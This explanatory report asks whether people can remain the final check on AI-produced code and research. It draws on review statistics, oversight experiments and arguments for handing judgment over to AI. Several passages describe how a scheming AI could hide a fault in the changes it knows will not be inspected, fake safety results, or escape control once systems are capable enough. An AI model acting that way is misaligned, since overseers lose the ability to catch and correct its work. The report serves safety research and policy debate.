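# Whether human verification can remain the final check on AI work

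## What does it mean for people to be the final check on AI work?

Companies now use artificial intelligence to write software, run experiments and draft analyses, and they usually still ask a person to approve the result. Verification means finding out whether work is correct and fit for its purpose without relying on the word of whoever produced it. The final check is the last judgment before anyone acts on the work. It can stop the work, and nobody accepts it on an AI's word. Whether people can continue to make that judgment is an open question in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. The volume of AI work alone makes this a practical question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026.

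### One change, waiting for approval

Suppose a company is training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The company wants the reward code to receive only the answer. If the model is rewarded for its reasoning, it may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and researchers would then lose a useful, if imperfect, way to tell what the model is trying to do. An AI agent has now rewritten part of the reward code to handle office tasks, and an engineer has to approve the change. It is 600 lines long and passes the tests, but one line gives the scorer the whole transcript, including the reasoning.

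The engineer is invented, but Anthropic disclosed a real fault of this kind in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of training episodes, and had also affected two earlier models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company.

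The value of the engineer's approval depends on how she reaches it. She may check the work directly by reading the code, tracing the data from the transcript to the scorer, and seeing that the scorer receives the reasoning.

She may also check it with help. Redwood Research proposes testing for this fault by altering only the reasoning in random transcripts and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, the scorer has access to the reasoning, and she can understand that result without reading all 600 lines. Another AI may also flag the line for her. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for defects before they merge, and a look back at past incidents on the company's chat site suggested that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The engineer can open the file and confirm a fault the reviewer flags, but she has nothing to confirm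 when it reports no faults, and by Anthropic's figure it would have missed about two thirds of those older bugs. AI help leaves the judgment with her as long as it gives her something to look at; otherwise, she has to take the result on trust.

Approval is nominal when a person signs off without the understanding, time or power needed to catch an error. For example, an engineer with thirty other changes in her queue reads the AI's summary of its own work, sees that the tests pass and approves the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension "meaningless". It is also hard to spot from outside, since the log shows her name whether or not she understood the change. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, a category in which a human supervises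 and approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a human can do both without understanding it. Checking code by hand does not guarantee understanding either. In a 2026 LeadDev survey covered by Inc. Russia, 82% of practitioners said that staff still check most or all AI-written code manually, yet 58% said they understood at most its general intent.

### What a real check requires

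Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing any AI system is effective only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. For the engineer, this means having evidence she can use, time to use it, the competence to understand it, and the power to stop the change.

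Each of these can be missing while the procedure looks intact. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. If the engineer's refusal only sends the change to a colleague who will approve it, she has a pseudo-option. Attention can also be missing, as in their example of a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include available time among the organisational conditions of oversight. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

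Competence is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing it with an oral examination, much like a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks a piece of research work, such as a change to a training recipe, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI assistance. Together, they must show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves. They do not have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour beyond what the industry at large understands.

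That exemption is reasonable, but the check is still limited because the engineer can know exactly what the change does to the reward code without knowing what training with it will do to the model. Anthropic found and described its own error but remained uncertain how far it had affected the finished model's reasoning.

In the rest of this report, people count as the final check only if, whenever bad work passes, a person has made a mistake on a question within their competence. For a question to be within someone's competence, they must also have the evidence and time to answer it. Otherwise, a company could meet this test by giving one engineer five hundred changes a day to review and blaming her for what she missed.

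People can be the final check even if they check badly. If the engineer had the result of the altered-reasoning test and misread it, she made the mistake and was still the final check. But if the decision depended entirely on the AI's assurance that the trained model would be no less honest, and nobody at the company could assess that claim, bad work could pass without any person making a mistake. This would be a handoff, which means acting on AI judgment that people cannot check, whether for one kind of task or for all. Some authors call it "deference" or "passing the buck".

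A person's choice to trust an AI counts as an error within their competence only if they had some way of getting it right. Someone could object that there is always a human error to find, since somebody chose to trust the AI, but they would need to show that the person had such a way. Engineers can judge an AI reviewer by planting known faults in code and counting how many it finds, but this works only for faults like the ones they planted, and they have no way of judging the reviewer on faults that nobody has thought of.

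### Questions that people can and cannot judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe this difference by calling tasks "crisp" or "fuzzy". A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Whether the reward code receives the reasoning is also a crisp question. A task is fuzzy if nobody can say precisely what makes an answer right. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus.

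Hard-to-supervise tasks are the problem, because they have no clear criteria of success and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. If reviewers erred at random, adding more of them would cancel out much of the error, but it would not correct a mistake they all share. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and consulting more physicists who believed in it would not have exposed the mistake.

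Both of the paper's main examples come from research on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. The first is judging how well indirect measurements predict a system's behavior in other situations. Researchers can't safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they measure stand-ins, such as its honesty on a set of test questions. The second is adding up evidence that is not independent. If ten studies each suggest that the next model is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption, a reader who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

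An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a goal that it hides from its overseers. A scheming agent might have put the faulty line into the reward code on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot relax their checking even after ruling out scheming. To show this, they set scheming aside and ask what could still go wrong. Training on human approval corrects only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Some will also look unlike anything a human would do. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this may not think to look for it.

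Human research is full of errors too, and in most fields later work corrects them. The paper accepts this but argues that an over-optimistic verdict on a dangerous system could lead to the system's release before any correction arrives. The concern that errors will build up unnoticed is still largely a forecast, since the paper acknowledges that many of the mistakes current models make are relatively easy to catch. However, the reward-code error shows that an ordinary slip with no hidden intent behind it can affect the training of several models before anyone notices.

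### Every output, a sample, or the system behind them

An engineer who reads every change has a chance to catch every fault. Gaube and colleagues call oversight at this level "real-time" and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient.

When there is too much to read, a person can read a sample, but how well that works depends on how common the fault is. Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the error that touched 8% of episodes, provided that the inspector knew to look for it. The chance that 100 random draws would all miss such a fault is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Even at 0.01%, 100 random draws would include a faulty case only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance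 of seeing one would take roughly 30,000 draws. Although rare, those cases fell near the end of training, and Redwood Research thinks they could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour.

Sampling also assumes that where faults occur doesn't depend on which changes a person inspects. A scheming system that could tell which changes would be inspected would put the fault in one of the others.

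The engineer can instead check the system that produces the outputs. Altering the reasoning and watching how the score responds is one such check, because it tests the scoring system rather than any single score. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe "systemic" oversight, in which developers watch how an AI behaves over many tasks, then retrain or redesign it. This can take little work. Redwood Research speculates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught such faults fairly reliably before training. But checking the system gives less certainty, because it relies on generalisation, meaning that behaviour tested on some tasks carries over to others.

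With samples and system checks, most of the work goes into use without anyone looking at it. The engineer can still be the final check on whether the stream of changes is good enough, but not on whether each change is correct. That is adequate where occasional faults are easy to repair, but much less reassuring where one fault could be ruinous.

### What "indefinitely" adds

An arrangement can pass the test today and fail it in two years even if nobody changes the rules, most visibly because the volume of work to check grows. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read those lines, and if they spend the same hours as before, they have an eighth as much time for each one. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume may overwhelm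 oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

The difficulty of the work would become a problem later, and adding reviewers would do less to solve it. More reviewers can read more code, but they can't do much about an argument built on concepts that no human has, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as possible in research on very advanced systems. Human checking can also become inadequate as the stakes rise, even if the work stays the same, because an error rate that was acceptable for a weak model may be intolerable for a powerful one. Redwood Research judges that the period in which such failures are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic" is already closing.

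Some researchers conclude that a handoff is inevitable. Three alternatives might avoid or at least delay it. One is decomposition, which splits a task too large or too hard to judge whole into smaller ones that people can do or check separately, and then recombines the results. Developers could also accept AI work only in a form that is easy to check, such as a proof that a simple program can verify or a report that points out the decisions its result depends on. Or they could slow AI progress to the speed of human review. Armin Ronacher's *the final bottleneck* (2026) describes an example of this on a small scale in the software project Pi, which automatically closes code contributions from anyone its maintainers do not already trust.

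## Why do some researchers think a handoff to AI judgment is unavoidable?

Researchers who expect a handoff seldom set out their reasoning step by step, but most of it fits a single argument:

1. AI systems will produce work faster than people can check it, and some of that work will be too difficult for anyone to judge.
2. No workaround, such as splitting the work into pieces or demanding it in an easily checked form, covers every critical task.
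3. Refusing to use unchecked work costs more than companies and governments will accept.
4. People will therefore act on AI judgment that they cannot verify.
5. Safety will then depend on whether that judgment is trustworthy.

Anyone who rejects one of the first three steps can resist the fourth.

### Too much work, and work that is too hard

The strongest evidence that AI work is outgrowing human checking is its volume. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister about companies that use AI to build their next models. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now manages AI work equal to almost six eight-hour days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of that work. The institute argued that if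 AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could affect later models. It also admitted that its forecasts are conjecture and that many of its figures come from the developers.

The time available for checking may shrink too. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each new model arrives sooner, so people have less time to establish that it is safe before it helps to build the next. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems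 build better AI systems.) Outsiders have to take some of these findings on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

The claim that AI work will become too difficult for people to check is more of a forecast. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman systems, wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes that statement and Leike's later concession that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. For now, people struggle to keep up with AI work mostly because there is so much of it.

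### Why workarounds might fail

The second step holds if every workaround fails for even one critical task, because people must then either do without AI judgment on that task or accept it unverified.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that making later AI systems trustworthy and deciding when to build them may be work that humans can't reliably check. This work is open-ended and conceptually confusing, and researchers get little feedback on whether they have done it well. They can't compare a decision to delay a new model with a known correct answer, and by the time they learn that the decision was wrong, the damage may be permanent.

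AI assistance might help a person judge such work, but nobody knows how much. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. He finds it hard to see how any amount of AI help would let them succeed, though he treats the general question as open.

### Why people might use the work anyway

A company could respond by using only AI work that humans have checked. Redwood Research thinks that will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI systems become more capable and the number of decisions they could make grows. METR reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence of real productivity,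 but managers who believe them will be reluctant to make everything wait for a human reviewer.

Carlsmith worries that safety research will fall behind if it still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, while AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems. He calls this a "recipe for disaster" and therefore wants developers to try extremely hard to automate alignment research.

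But he does not think automation requires a handoff. People could evaluate automated research as it comes out and intervene only when they find a problem, contributing to its safety without slowing it down. This works only while they can still recognise bad research, but it means someone can accept everything Carlsmith argues about speed and still reject step 4.

The record so far gives him some support. METR found that Anthropic's human researchers remained in control of the process and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, so the company sped up a great deal without handing over everything. But people can control the process without checking its output, and METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

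### From using AI judgment to depending on it

People who act on AI judgment they cannot verify might still be protected by other safeguards, such as monitoring an AI's actions and restricting what it can access. Researchers call this approach "control" when it aims to prevent serious harm even if the AI is working against its developers. Redwood Research expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. The fifth step assumes this, or at least that control won't stop an honest but badly mistaken AI from doing great damage.

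A handoff can happen without anyone announcing it. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, they do as much work as 5,000 people in an eight-hour day. A researcher may still approve each new model, but she would have little chance of noticing if the agents had faked some of the safety results. Redwood Research suspects that companies will deny deferring to AI because it sounds frightening. They could then avoid showing that their systems are aligned enough to deserve that deference.

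### Four senses of "unavoidable"

A handoff is technically unavoidable on a task if people could not check the work with any amount of time, money or help. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK institute warns that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that no method can work. Even if that were proved, people could avoid a handoff by declining to use results they can't check.

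A handoff is unavoidable in the economic sense if people could still check the work, but a company that insisted on it would lose to one that didn't. A rule that bound every competitor would remove much of this pressure, so companies may be able to avoid the handoff collectively even if no single company could do so alone.

Some researchers think a handoff is politically unavoidable because governments and companies will never agree on a rule to prevent it. Transformer describes the leading American and Chinese developers as trapped in a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, in which none seems willing to slow down unless everyone else does. The evidence is mixed. The Indian Express reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.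 Voicing support doesn't show that a company would actually slow down. But believing that agreement is impossible can make it less likely, since few people campaign for what they think can't happen.

Finally, a handoff may be the least bad choice when time is short. This is the claim Redwood Research makes most directly. If developers are in a great rush and cannot gain more time, it considers full deference "likely our best available strategy", preferably to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. In the essay, it gives no argument for this view, and it warns that a rushed handoff poses "huge risks" and that gaining more time would be much better. If time is short enough, Redwood Research thinks it could even make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming, because the alternative might be worse, for example if a more reckless developer were about to take the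 lead.

The case for handoff is a judgment about which bad option to choose in an emergency, and it no longer holds if more time becomes available. Redwood Research itself mentions alternatives, including a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research, but expects them to be harder to achieve. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, similarly told Transformer that "if progress speeds up, you don't have better options". The case is therefore based mostly on competition and lack of time, and much less on any demonstrated limit on what people can verify.

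### Some tasks or all of them

The engineer from the previous section could check for herself whether a change lets the scorer see a model's reasoning, but rely on an AI to judge how training with the change will affect the model. That would be a handoff on one task. Redwood Research expects this task-by-task deference to become important well before full deference, in which people trust AI systems with virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people would have no control over the AI systems if they turned out to be seeking power.

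One critical task that resists every workaround is enough to satisfy the argument's second step, but it supports a handoff only on that task. The case for a handoff on everything must also show that such tasks make up most of the work, or that people are too slow to stay involved even where they could still judge well. Redwood Research makes the claim about speed. It recommends moving to full deference once AI systems are good enough to keep improving their own alignment and judgment, since human labour could quickly become very uncompetitive.

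Redwood Research doubts that letting AI do the work while people make the largest strategic decisions would much reduce how trustworthy the AI has to be. People who base decisions on advice they can't assess are still relying on the adviser. Redwood's plan does keep people in charge of long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed. It also requires the AI systems to keep accepting correction from some group of humans, though those people might not know when to overrule an AI.

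### The case against

Some opponents of a handoff think nobody should permit one. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* applies the same rule to AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

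A company could satisfy the wording of this rule by having an engineer help run the training and sign off on a model she did not understand. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* goes further and would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. But somebody at the authority would still have to be able to judge the proof.

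The British government has since taken up a similar principle. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham insists that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposes an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The proposal does not provide a method for telling when AI is going wrong, but it bears on whether a handoff is politically unavoidable, because a government that will chair the G20 in 2027 is trying to prevent one.

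Others would slow or stop the development that creates the problem. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the available fixes for AI misbehaviour are "promising but partial" and that developers may need to slow down or stop. Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. If he is even roughly right, using unchecked AI work could do far more harm than refusing to use it.

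Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, accepts much of the argument about volume, writing that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the AI systems that companies hope to use for research. But she regards the handoff as a plan made by particular companies, and believes the public would try to stop them if it knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks a halt is possible, writing, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." He is pessimistic about where AI development is heading, but he can deny that a handoff is inevitable without thinking a halt is likely.

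Another objection is that even if people rely on work they can't fully check, they don't first have to believe the AI is aligned. A company could divide its research among many narrow systems, none of which seems capable of much harm alone, and have them check each other's work for mistakes and signs of deception. People would then have a reason to trust the work without relying on any one system, much as they trust banks without assuming that every clerk is honest. The arrangement would still be a handoff by this report's definition wherever people couldn't judge the result, and it would fail if the systems shared a blind spot or worked together to deceive their overseers.

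### Which steps the alternatives attack

Decomposition is one response to the claim that no workaround covers every critical task. If people can judge every piece of a task, and whether the pieces add up to a sound whole, they don't have to take the result on trust. Another response is to require work in a form that is easy to check, which also eases the problem of volume because reviewers have less to read. The two methods together would have to cover every critical task to refute the claim completely, but each task they do cover is one fewer to hand over.

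Slowing AI progress to the speed of human review would weaken the first step, because reviewers would have less new work to check at any one time. If competitors slowed down together, it would also weaken the third step, because a company that refused to use unchecked work would no longer fall behind. For questions that people would get wrong however long they had, a slowdown would have to last until someone found a better way to check the AI's answers, or people would have to leave those answers unused.

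## How much AI work do people still check, and how well?

Software development offers the best evidence on how much AI work people still check, because developers keep records of who wrote each change and who reviewed it. In those records, AI output has grown much faster than human review. Evidence on how well people check comes mostly from experiments with non-experts and older models. Participants missed many of the AI's errors even though they knew it made some.

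### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and had passed 80% by May 2026. These are the companies' own counts, and all three sell AI coding tools. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic published its figures, it was preparing to go public and urging an industry-wide pause in AI development, so it had reasons to present Claude as both productive and alarming.

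By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of research and development in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. The work Claude led consists of tasks it mostly completed from a high-level request, so the 26% figure comes closer to measuring who made the decisions than the share of code written by AI does.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Better models probably explain much of that rise. But another Claude model grades the sessions, and it counts one as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. A session with an error the engineer never noticed could therefore count as a success, and the rate could rise partly because people check less.

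Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once AI writes it equally well, and to review it instead. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, it predicts, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". A bottleneck would at least mean that people still looked at everything, but a company can also remove the bottleneck by letting work through without human review.

### Where the extra work goes

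*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

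If these figures share a baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, or roughly 60% more per reviewer. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company kept pace by having more pull requests skip human review, as its reviewers had not sped up enough to handle them all.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken more care than with human-written ones. After the researchers adjusted for author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, although some of that delay may have been waiting time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which similarly found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also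 cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review.

A before-and-after comparison at one company can't show that AI alone caused the change. The totals also don't show what kinds of changes went unreviewed. An unreviewed pull request that corrects a spelling mistake counts the same as one that changes the code that scores a model during training, even though skipping review is sensible for the first and could be disastrous for the second.

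### Less comment on each line

Open-source projects have mostly kept human review. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' changes that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same as in 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors.

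Human review fell much further for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% to about 15%. Part of the drop in review reflects newer projects entering the data, since the review rate fell only to around 40% among projects active throughout. The researchers also selected these accounts only by volume, so some may run older kinds of automation.

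Reviewers now comment less per line of code than they did in early 2024, when they left about four comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 per thousand lines on changes with no detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of declining attention, but caution that such measures do not prove poor understanding.

Most of that decline comes from the changes getting longer. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts include machine-generated files, which nobody would read closely, so attention to the code that matters may have fallen less than the headline figure.

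It is harder to establish whether this harms the software. McIntosh and colleagues (2014, cited by Bodkin and colleagues) found that in three open-source projects, participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release. The study long predates AI coding agents, and AI code may need more checking than human code, or less.

Some people at the leading companies describe a bigger change than any of these figures show. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, read the first copy's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half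 model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage of AI adoption where people manage "by exception", stepping in only when something seems to need them.

Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks, which are three people's impressions rather than measurements. Selsam's come from a personal statement on AI risk, where he had reason to emphasize the worst of what he saw. But OpenAI and Anthropic publish no figures on how much AI output their staff understand, so outsiders have little other evidence.

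### Agreeing with a machine that is usually right

People who review AI work may still miss its errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong. It often combines with confirmation bias, the more general habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who expects the AI to be right will notice the correct parts of its work and may explain away signs of an error.

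Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people check an AI that they know is usually, but not always, right. In an online experiment, 192 participants answered four difficult two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned a 2023 OpenAI model (which the paper calls GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others) and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four. They also advised participants on how to question the model, such as by restarting the conversation to see whether its answers changed.

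Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer every time.

That average is a poor measure of how well people work as a final check, because somebody who accepted every answer would score 75% without catching any errors. The 192 cases in which the model had been wrong are more informative. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of them, fewer than they would have got by tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation, which left little for the participant to catch. In 40, or about one in five of the 192, participants clearly worked out the right answer for themselves, by catching the model in a contradiction, piecing together what it told them, or both. The averages also imply that participants went wrong on nearly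 a fifth of the questions that the model had got right.

Half the participants had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result is promising but not settled.

A typical participant spent seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that gave 106 freelancers in the UK about 20 minutes to research each question online. The freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question.

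Freelancers who had the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions judged that only about 40% would have led a non-expert to anything useful.

More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help somewhat. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated any claim they could confirm as support for the whole answer. The effect persisted among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

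An engineer could make the same mistake with an AI's summary of code it wrote. She might check three of the summary's claims, find them accurate and approve the change with more confidence, even though the bug is in a line the summary does not mention.

Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this pattern would be expected if seeing the AI's answer pulls both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's accuracy. That helps the weak ones, but it would be a serious problem for a reviewer whose job is to notice what the AI got wrong. It may be better for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's.

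### Whether a person improves on a good AI

An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like a simple, working method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a more capable system.

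Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and offer a less hopeful explanation. Conversations about factual questions averaged 4.5 turns when they led to a correct answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one, and a replication showed the same pattern. If people had been exposing the model's errors by questioning it, one might expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often. Participants may instead have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This would make them more accurate than either the person or the model alone as long as each could correctly answer questions the other couldn't, but the advantage would shrink as models became able to answer more of the questions people can.

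The reanalysis does not show that questioning a model does harm, because hard questions take longer to discuss and people get more of them wrong however they approach them. On a separate reading-comprehension test, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result.

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better, while adding the AI improved them when the person was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving work does, while people and AI together did well at creating content. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

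A human reviewer can still be worth keeping once a company's AI is better, because experiments of this kind typically treat every answer as equally important. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless changes but stops one that would have ruined a training run has a poor average, yet she is still worth employing. But she has to be able to recognise the ruinous change, and in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues most people could not reliably tell which answers were wrong.

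These experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier. Better models make fewer mistakes, so less bad work reaches the reviewer, but the mistakes they do make could be harder to catch. Some participants caught GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 out by noticing that it contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive. They also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI argued for one answer to a question and was right only half the time. When the AI was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

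A more accurate AI also gives people more reason to stop checking its work. When one answer in four is wrong, a reviewer is often reminded that checking is worthwhile. If only one in a thousand were wrong, she could go months without finding an error, and agreeing every time would look like good judgement until she approved a wrong answer.

### What happens to people who stop doing the work

Reviewers mostly learn what bad code looks like by writing some and having to fix it. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge lose their skills. The machine takes over the routine work that kept them in practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need those skills most.

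Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran randomised experiments on software developers learning a new programming library. They report that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and that on average it did not make them significantly faster. Reading and debugging are much of what a code reviewer does.

The experiments show that people learned less, not that experts forget what they already know. An engineer with twenty years' experience may keep her judgement long after she stops writing code, while a replacement who has worked with AI from the start may never acquire it. If skill disappears this way, a company could check AI work well for years and then find that nobody it hires can do it.

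Early signs suggest that experienced staff are affected too. One Anthropic employee told the company that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are isolated comments, and the second employee may have lost track of a project without losing any skill. But even a skilled reviewer can't judge a change to a system she no longer understands.

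### How much better trained experts might do

None of these experiments tested people like the engineers who approve changes at an AI company. *Confirmation bias* used questions chosen to be hard for its participants, few of whom had professional experience in law or medicine. A surgeon reading an AI's answer about surgery would know which claims to doubt. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people add most where they are better than the AI, and experts are better than the AI at more tasks than non-experts are.

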